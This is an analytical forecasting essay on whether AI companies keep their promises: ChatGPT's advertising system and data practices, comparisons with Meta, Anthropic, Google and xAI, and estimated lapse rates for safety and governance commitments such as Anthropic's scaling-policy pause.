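AI companies have not yet followed the same path, by the definition in the first section. In late August, SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI was heading for more than $40 billion a year in total revenue. Even the $3 billion annual rate for advertising is less than 8% of that, a smaller share than Amazon's 9.6%.

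OpenAI would also keep much of this income if it deleted its records of individuals, because contextual ads suit a chatbot for the same reason they suit a search engine.

But OpenAI has a lot of room to earn more. The $3 billion rate comes to $2.50 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, while Meta earns about $55 for each daily user. The comparison is rough, because many ChatGPT users pay for ad-free plans or live where ChatGPT doesn't show ads.

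### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI runs its ad system separately from the model that writes ChatGPT's answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the ad system finds candidate ads.

Suppose Joan, the runner with the bad knee, asks ChatGPT to compare cushioned running shoes. The system turns the conversation into search queries and an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so the system can quickly find ads related to the conversation. A language model also interprets the chat and picks candidate ads.

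Advertisers help by supplying "context hints", which are descriptions of the conversations where they want their ads to appear. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a guide for advertisers, says a hint doesn't guarantee that an ad will appear in any particular conversation.

The candidates then compete in what OpenAI calls a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". The guide doesn't give the formula, but in the usual version the system multiplies each bid by the estimated chance of a click:

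| Advertiser | Bid per click | Chance of a click | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe maker | $4 | 3% | 12 cents |
| Gym | $5 | 1% | 5 cents |

The shoe maker wins despite bidding less. It pays about $1.67 a click (5 cents ÷ 0.03), just enough to match the gym's score of 5 cents. Since 3% of people click, OpenAI earns an average of 5 cents each time it shows the ad.

Now suppose Joan's earlier chats show that she is training for a marathon, and this doubles the shoe maker's chance of a click to 6%. The price falls to about 83 cents a click, and OpenAI still earns 5 cents. It earns more only if the chats also show that she is more likely to click the runner-up's ad. If the gym's chance doubles to 2%, for example, OpenAI earns 10 cents.

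Personal data is therefore worth much more to a platform with many advertisers competing for the same person. OpenAI has quickly recruited tens of thousands of advertisers, and The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that it also made deals with two companies whose software brings in bids from elsewhere.

### Does OpenAI use past chats to choose ads?

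Yes, unless the user has turned this off or lives somewhere that requires their consent first. Press accounts differ because they describe different users.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, wrote on 31 August that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats played no part in choosing ads, "at least not yet". Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, pointed out the same day that this is true of the generic ads shown to Europeans who haven't agreed to personalised ones, but that memory does play a part in choosing personalised ads.

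OpenAI's documents support Cornelißen. On launch day, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) listed "your past chats" among the things it matched ads to. *Ads in ChatGPT*, the current help page, says that if people have personalisation and memory switched on, ChatGPT may use its memories and their recent chats to select an ad. If they turn personalisation off, it uses only the current chat and basic facts such as language and general location.

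In Europe, by contrast, OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) makes consent the legal basis for using past chats to choose ads. Without consent, OpenAI chooses ads based on the current chat, location, time of day and type of device. According to its help page, personalised ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

In January OpenAI described its ads as relevant to "your current conversation", and 24 days later it added past chats as a basis for them. ChatGPT therefore started with behavioural advertising in the United States. OpenAI had mentioned that users could turn off personalisation, so adding past chats did not break a promise. But Gmail took up to ten years to move from ads based on the open message to ads based on stored mail, while OpenAI made the equivalent change before ChatGPT showed its first ad.

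### The launch terms and the current ones

OpenAI has kept the main promises, as far as outsiders can tell, but many of the details around them have changed:

| Subject | January and February 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| What advertisers learn | Total views and clicks | Also total purchases and similar results |
| What OpenAI learns from advertisers | Not mentioned | What people buy from them |
| Targeting | "Guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting" | Location targeting and custom audiences |
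| Topics without ads | "Sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics" | Sensitive topics, including "personal health, mental health, or politics" |
| Who sees ads | Logged-in adults | Some logged-out users too |
| Cost of refusing ads on the free plan | Fewer messages | Fewer messages, and no image generation or deep research |

OpenAI had called the launch a test and said that it would expand, so most of these changes broke no promise. The narrower wording on health comes closest to breaking one. Some health and financial companies can now advertise if they meet strict criteria, though not beside personal health conversations, so Joan should see no ad when she asks about her knee. But this rule covers where ads appear, and it doesn't by itself stop her question from affecting an ad in a later chat about shoes.

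The purchase data OpenAI receives matters more in the long run. Advertisers can put a piece of OpenAI's code, the Pixel, on their websites to report what visitors do there. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) allows the company to use advertisers' data to "measure and improve the effectiveness of ads". The European policy goes slightly further and mentions showing people more relevant ads. Facebook began collecting data through its Like button in 2010 but didn't use it to choose ads until 2014.

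On other platforms, custom audiences let an advertiser upload a list of its customers, which the platform matches to accounts. This would count as narrow targeting only if OpenAI accepts short lists.

#### Sharing data with marketing partners

Since the spring, OpenAI has also sent data to social networks and large advertising platforms to help it advertise ChatGPT on other companies' sites. The data includes identifiers such as cookie numbers, IP addresses and scrambled email addresses, and details such as whether someone has signed up for the free plan. OpenAI doesn't share conversations, and people can opt out.

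EMARKETER's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow* called this a departure from the promise never to sell users' data to advertisers, while accepting that the new policy doesn't authorise sales. I think "departure" is too strong, because OpenAI is passing on limited data to promote itself, and nobody has shown that it gives ChatGPT's advertisers anything about individuals. However, some state laws call what OpenAI is doing "sharing for cross-context behavioral advertising", and few users who read "we never sell your data" would have expected it.

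#### Promises that outsiders can't check

NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that users can't check whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted ChatGPT's answers to favour a product. It also doubts that a model can reliably recognise sensitive topics among billions of personal questions.

OpenAI replies that the ads run on separate systems and that advertisers can't alter ChatGPT's responses. If so, a shoe maker can't pay to have ChatGPT praise its shoes. But the separation wouldn't stop OpenAI from training the model to keep people chatting or steer them towards shopping, which would bring in more money without any advertiser's involvement. Hitzig warned of this danger, citing reports that OpenAI had already tried to increase ChatGPT's number of daily users. Outside researchers have begun to study the ads. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and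 Metaxa, 2026), for example, analyses who sees them. But these researchers can't observe how OpenAI trains its models.

### What the other companies did

#### Meta

Meta moved first and gave users less choice. On 1 October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. In its example, someone who chats about hiking then sees ads for hiking boots. More than a billion people used the assistant every month at the time.

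Users can opt out only by not using the assistant. Meta left out the European Union, Britain and South Korea at first. It told critics that it had given advance notice and would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation for ads.

This fits Meta's incentives, because the chats supply the clues to what people want to buy that its feeds lack.

#### Anthropic

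Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has made a stricter promise about ads but loosened its promise about data. In June 2024 it wrote that it did not train its models on users' data without their "explicit permission". On 28 August 2025 it changed its terms to let it train on new and resumed chats from consumers, including paying ones, unless they refused. Existing users had to choose by 8 October, on a screen with permission already switched on. For users who allowed training, Anthropic would keep chats for five years instead of 30 days.

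Anthropic replied that the data would make its models safer and more capable, that users could change the setting at any time, and that it didn't sell their data. The change didn't apply to its business customers. It brought Anthropic closer to OpenAI, which already trained on consumers' chats by default. I score the 2024 promise as partly kept, because Anthropic did ask, but a switch that is already on is weak evidence of explicit permission.

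Training on chats gives an AI company a reason to keep more records for longer, and the company may later use those records for other purposes. But training is different from ad targeting, so it doesn't make the company a surveillance business.

On 4 February 2026, five days before ads appeared in ChatGPT, Anthropic promised that Claude would stay ad-free. It argued that people share sensitive things with a chatbot and shouldn't have to wonder whether it is trying to sell them something. It also ran Super Bowl commercials mocking ads in chatbots. Altman called the commercials "clearly dishonest", saying OpenAI would never put ads inside answers as the commercials suggested. He said ads let OpenAI serve billions of people who can't afford a subscription, while Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people.

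Anthropic gets most of its money from businesses, so refusing ads costs it much less than it would cost OpenAI, just as blocking trackers cost Apple less than it would have cost Google. Anthropic also left itself room to change the decision, promising to explain its reasons if it ever had to "revisit" it, but no ads are known to have appeared in Claude since.

#### Google and xAI

Google has put ads in its AI search summaries since October 2024, but has been slower to put them in its Gemini chatbot. In mid-January 2026 it insisted that it had no current plans for ads in Gemini, according to Fortune (2026). It had also told Gemini users that it wasn't using their chats to show them ads, and would tell them clearly if this changed. Both statements are in the present tense, like Facebook's about the Like button. That month Google also began letting some American subscribers connect Gemini to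 their Gmail, photos and search history. Although users have to agree to it, combining this data would make it much easier to target ads later.

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. In July 2024 his social network, X, began letting xAI train Grok by default on users' posts and their chats with Grok. The Irish data-protection regulator took X to court, and X agreed to stop using Europeans' posts from that spring and summer. In August 2025 Musk openly told advertisers they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions, and said the money would help buy computer chips.

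Perplexity, an AI search company, started testing ads in November 2024 but said in February 2026 that it was phasing them out because they could make users doubt its answers.

### The scores

"Not so far" means that a warning hasn't come true but still could.

| Claim | Made by | Date | Verdict | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads will be a last resort for OpenAI | Altman | May 2024 | Cannot be scored | – |
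| Anthropic will train on users' data only with explicit permission | Anthropic (a promise) | June 2024 | Came true in part | 1 year 2 months |
| ChatGPT will carry ads | Privacy International (reworded) | November 2024 | Came true | 1 year 3 months |
| Companies will use chat records to personalise ads | Privacy International (reworded) | November 2024 | Came true, first at Meta | 1 year 1 month |
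| Ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers | OpenAI (a promise) | January 2026 | Came true so far, on public evidence | – |
| OpenAI will not sell users' data to advertisers | OpenAI (a promise) | January 2026 | Came true so far, on public evidence | – |
| OpenAI will always offer a way to avoid ads | OpenAI (a promise) | January 2026 | Came true so far | – |
| Claude will stay free of ads | Anthropic (a promise) | February 2026 | Came true so far | – |
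| ChatGPT's ads will become a sophisticated platform | Battelle | February 2026 | Came true | At most 7 months |
| Later ads will break OpenAI's principles | Hitzig (reworded) | February 2026 | Not so far | – |

The warnings about the older platforms took a median of seven years to come true. AI companies have covered the same ground much faster:

| Step | Older platform | AI company |
|---|---|---|
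| From a founder's criticism of ads to the first ads | Google: about 2 years | OpenAI: 1 year 9 months |
| From the first ads to charging per click | Google: 1 year 4 months | OpenAI: 10 weeks |
| From the first ads to using stored records to choose them | Google: 8 years 5 months | OpenAI: none |
| From a warning about private messages to ads based on stored ones | Gmail: at most 10 years | Meta: 1 year 1 month |

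Google had to invent much of its advertising business, while OpenAI could hire people who had built one and sell to companies that already knew how to buy clicks. Users were also used to personalised ads by 2026. But part of the difference comes from when the warnings were written. Privacy International wrote after chatbots already had ads, while the Gmail critics wrote within a week of Gmail's announcement.

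Hitzig's warning is harder to judge because it is about promises less than a year old. Three of OpenAI's promises, about answers, selling data and a way to avoid ads, are specific enough to track. At the 9% yearly rate from the previous section, there was a 79% chance that all three would last until now, so their survival is weak evidence about whether she was right.

At the same rate, each promise has a 36% chance of lapsing by early 2031. The chance that at least one lapses would be 74% if the three were independent, and 36% if they either all lapsed or all held. The true figure is probably in between, since one company under one set of pressures will decide all three. The promise about selling data is probably the safest, as such promises were among the older platforms.

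## What should a forecaster expect of AI companies' other promises?

AI companies have also promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, hold back models they can't make safe, and give people other than investors control of the company. The tech platforms' record is almost entirely about data and advertising, so a forecaster needs a reason to think that it applies to a promise to stop training a dangerous model.

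The usual reason is an analogy with Google:

1. The founders of AI companies started with high ideals, as Google's did.
2. They need a great deal of money, as Google did after the dot-com crash.
3. Nobody can make them keep their promises.
4. So they will drop promises that cost them money, as Google did.

Google is only one company, though, and people cite it in this argument because it changed. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating probabilities from a few cases, shows how little a forecaster can learn from one. A forecaster who starts at 50% and sees s lapses in n cases should put the chance of a lapse in the next case at (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Google alone gives 2/3, or 67%. Adding Wikipedia, whose owner also ran short of money but refused ads, brings the estimate back to 2/4, or 50%.

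The 14 promises in the earlier count are better evidence because they come from several companies. But Facebook and the companies it bought account for half of the promise-years, and none of the promises is about safety. How far they apply to AI companies depends on whether the three premises are true.

### Founders' ideals

Google's ideals were little more than a slogan, "Don't be evil", while OpenAI built its ideals into its legal structure, then changed that structure when it needed money. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with pledges of $1 billion, but had received only about $130 million of that by 2019. That March it set up a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, with any further returns going to the non-profit.

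In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days after almost all the staff threatened to leave. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the non-profit's control of the company. It abandoned that proposal in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 it dropped its promise to cap investors' returns. It kept its promise of non-profit control, since the non-profit retained about 26% of the company and the power to appoint its directors.

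Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Willison (2026) found that the purpose had hardly changed since 2021, when it was to develop AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called this status a bigger deal than Google's motto or OpenAI's non-profit foundation. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty, so the status protects directors who want to keep a promise that reduces profits more than it restrains directors who don't.

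High ideals can also give a company a reason to break a promise. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company can pull the rest of the industry towards safer practices, and can do so more effectively if it is in the lead. Someone who believes this can sincerely give up a safety promise if keeping it would make the company lose its lead.

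#### The promise to pause

Anthropic dropped a safety promise in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out which safeguards it would need before building more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind.

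Version 3.0 removed this commitment. Anthropic (2026) explained that tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition".

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better for the company to be honest about this than to keep a commitment it wouldn't follow. But they note that many people had read the promise as binding and that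 Anthropic hadn't corrected them. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word.

Anthropic's promise should count as lapsed after two years and five months, because the company knew how people understood it and benefited from their trust. Facebook's assurances about the Like button counted as lapsed for the same reason.

Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause is narrower than the old promise, which also covered training, and Anthropic can end it at any time. It is still evidence against the analogy with Google, which never stopped selling a product to honour a promise it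 had already withdrawn.

### The need for money

Anthropic lost $23.3 billion on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Its difficulties are smaller than this figure suggests, because most of the loss was an accounting charge on financing agreements. Fortune reported an operating loss of only $567 million.

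Anthropic's spending commitments are a better measure of the pressure. The company has agreed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. It has to spend $70 billion of this within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments.

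Anthropic faces a different kind of pressure from the one Google faced in 2001, when Google's investors threatened to pull out. Anthropic has plenty of money, but it has to keep growing to meet its commitments. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand before it listed its shares. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the listing on 19 November raised more than $81 billion, the most ever. *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (Irish Times, 2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience.

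The commitments make a pause expensive. Anthropic has committed $70 billion for the next year, or about $5.8 billion a month, and would owe it even if it stopped training new models. Payments over a three-month pause would total $17.5 billion, though Anthropic could use some of the computers to run existing models for customers.

However, Anthropic has little to gain from advertising. Its revenue is about $68 billion a year at the third quarter's rate. If Claude earned as much from ads as ChatGPT recently did, an annualised $3 billion, that would add about 4% to Anthropic's revenue. The pressure is therefore a much greater threat to promises that slow the company down than to its promise about ads. Google, by contrast, earned most of its revenue from advertising, and its data promises limited what it could earn from ads.

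### Enforcement

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether AI companies keep unenforced promises. Fifteen companies signed the eight commitments in 2023, and Apple signed in 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders try to break its models, and looked for evidence in the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. Two people separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and question. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

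The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this.

These scores measure public evidence, so a company that protects its weights but publishes nothing about it would also score zero. They also can't show whether a company acted because of its promise. But all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them, while only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share private information with the government. Companies seem most reliable when a promise matches their commercial interests, as the older platforms' promises not to sell data did.

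Laws now cover some of these promises. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York and the European Union have similar requirements. A company can still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

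Anthropic also keeps its legal obligations in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI regulation, complains that the framework has no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses internally.

Competition can weaken or strengthen AI companies' promises. Anthropic gave it as a reason for dropping its pause commitment, and OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. But Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published its first one. They also welcome Anthropic's new commitment to match a rival's better safeguards if the cost is similar.

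### Who controls the companies?

Anthropic has unusual protection from its shareholders. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that its seven founders jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on almost everything. They keep these votes even if they give away most of their other shares, as each has pledged to do. The special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it.

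Founder control didn't stop Facebook from breaking its promises when Mark Zuckerberg could outvote all other shareholders combined. At Anthropic, it means only that the founders couldn't blame shareholders if they abandoned a promise.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a bigger difference, because neither Google nor Facebook had anything like it. Its trustees elect a majority of Anthropic's board, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes them as "financially disinterested". Since April 2026 they have also been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. But Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

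Employees could push companies to keep their safety promises or to break them. Amodei writes that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. But OpenAI's staff helped defeat the company's non-profit board in 2023, when many of them were hoping to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Now that Anthropic's shares trade on the stock market, its employees can also lose a lot of money if a safety decision hurts the share price.

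### A count of other promises

In October 2026 Calvin listed nine criticisms of Anthropic's conduct, including the dropped pause. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying the release of its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. We can't estimate a base rate from either list, because each man chose examples that supported his case.

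The table instead applies the earlier method to eight well-known promises about safety, governance and the use of AI.

| Promise | Made | Years | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google will not build AI for weapons | June 2018 | 6.7 | Lapsed |
| OpenAI will cap its investors' returns | March 2019 | 6.6 | Lapsed |
| OpenAI's non-profit will control the company | March 2019 | 7.7 | Holds |
| OpenAI will spend a fifth of its computing power on controlling future AI | July 2023 | 0.9 | Lapsed, according to press reports |
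| Anthropic will pause if its safeguards fall behind | September 2023 | 2.4 | Lapsed |
| Anthropic will test its models every three months | September 2023 | 1.1 | Lapsed |
| Anthropic will add safeguards to models that could help make biological weapons | September 2023 | 3.2 | Holds |
| A trust will elect most of Anthropic's board | September 2023 | 3.2 | Holds |

Five of the eight promises lapsed in 31.8 promise-years, or about 16% a year, compared with 9% for promises about data and ads. With so few lapses, the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 37%. The list also over-represents broken promises, as the earlier one probably did. This list is weak evidence that AI companies break promises faster than older companies did, but it gives no reason to expect them to do better.

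The testing promise is the least dramatic and may be the most typical. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reported finishing one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. The reason is sensible and the change probably did little harm, but a forecast that the three-month rule would last would have been wrong within 13 months.

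### Will Claude stay free of ads until the end of 2029?

The answer is no if, before 1 January 2030, Anthropic shows any user of its own Claude apps a message or recommendation that another company paid for. A test in one country would count. Anthropic's promotions of its own products would not count, nor would ads in other companies' products that run on Claude.

The forecast starts from the 9% yearly lapse rate, which implies a 24% chance of ads over the 3.07 years to the deadline. The closest cases are WhatsApp, Netflix and Ello, which refused to run ads. Together they had two lapses in about 23 years, or 8.7% a year.

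The next table adjusts the yearly rate one step at a time. The sizes of the adjustments are judgements.

| Adjustment | Multiply by | Yearly rate | Chance of ads by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | – | 8.9% | 24% |
| The earlier count probably missed many kept promises | 0.75 | 6.7% | 19% |
| Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and has little to gain from ads | 0.5 | 3.3% | 10% |
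| It has huge spending commitments and new public shareholders | 1.5 | 5.0% | 14% |
| AI companies have moved faster than older ones, and Anthropic left itself room to reconsider | 1.3 | 6.5% | 18% |

This leaves an 82% chance that Claude stays free of ads. The adjustment for business revenue matters most, since without it the chance of ads would be 33% rather than 18%. That adjustment could become out of date, because a company that refuses ads while it is growing may reconsider when growth stops. Netflix did so in 2022 under Reed Hastings, who now sits on Anthropic's board. A fall in Claude's subscriptions would be a good reason to raise the estimated chance of ads.

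### Will Anthropic's promise of Risk Reports last three years?

When Anthropic dropped the pause, it promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models. This promise suits a forecast because it is recent, specific and easy to check. Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July.

The promise counts as weakened if either of these things happens before 5 December 2029:

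- Anthropic adopts a policy that allows more than six months between reports, or that requires them to cover fewer models than version 3.4 does.
- It lets more than seven months pass without publishing a report. The extra month keeps a trivial delay from deciding the question.

If a new law replaced the reports with something at least as detailed and public, the promise would count as unweakened.

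The 16% rate for safety and governance promises is the natural starting point:

| Adjustment | Multiply by | Yearly rate | Chance of weakening within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | – | 15.7% | 38% |
| The list favours broken promises | 0.7 | 11.0% | 28% |
| New laws demand similar information, so dropping the reports would save little work | 0.7 | 7.7% | 21% |
| Anthropic often rewrites the policy, and a small change or a late report would be enough | 2.5 | 19.3% | 44% |

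This gives a 56% chance that the promise survives unweakened. The last adjustment is large because Anthropic revised the policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, and at least three of those revisions loosened something. The October 2024 revision lengthened the testing interval, the May 2025 revision narrowed the kinds of insider that Anthropic's security against theft had to stop, and the February 2026 revision dropped the pause. At that pace, Anthropic would loosen the policy about three more times before the deadline, though perhaps not in its rules on Risk Reports.

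Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic published the first report with the new policy and another in August 2026. By its own assessment in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it also met a goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards almost three months early. Neither fact is strong evidence yet, because the promise is less than a year old and would have had an 86% chance of lasting this long even at the 19% rate.

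Anthropic was founded on safety, but a forecaster has more reason to trust its promise about ads than its promise about safety reports. A single ad in Claude would obviously break a famous promise and bring in little money. Lengthening the gap between reports would take one more edit to a document that Anthropic describes as "living", and few people outside the field would notice. The next report is due by the end of February 2027. If it arrives on time, the chance that the reporting promise survives to the deadline should rise slightly, mostly because there will be less time left to break it.
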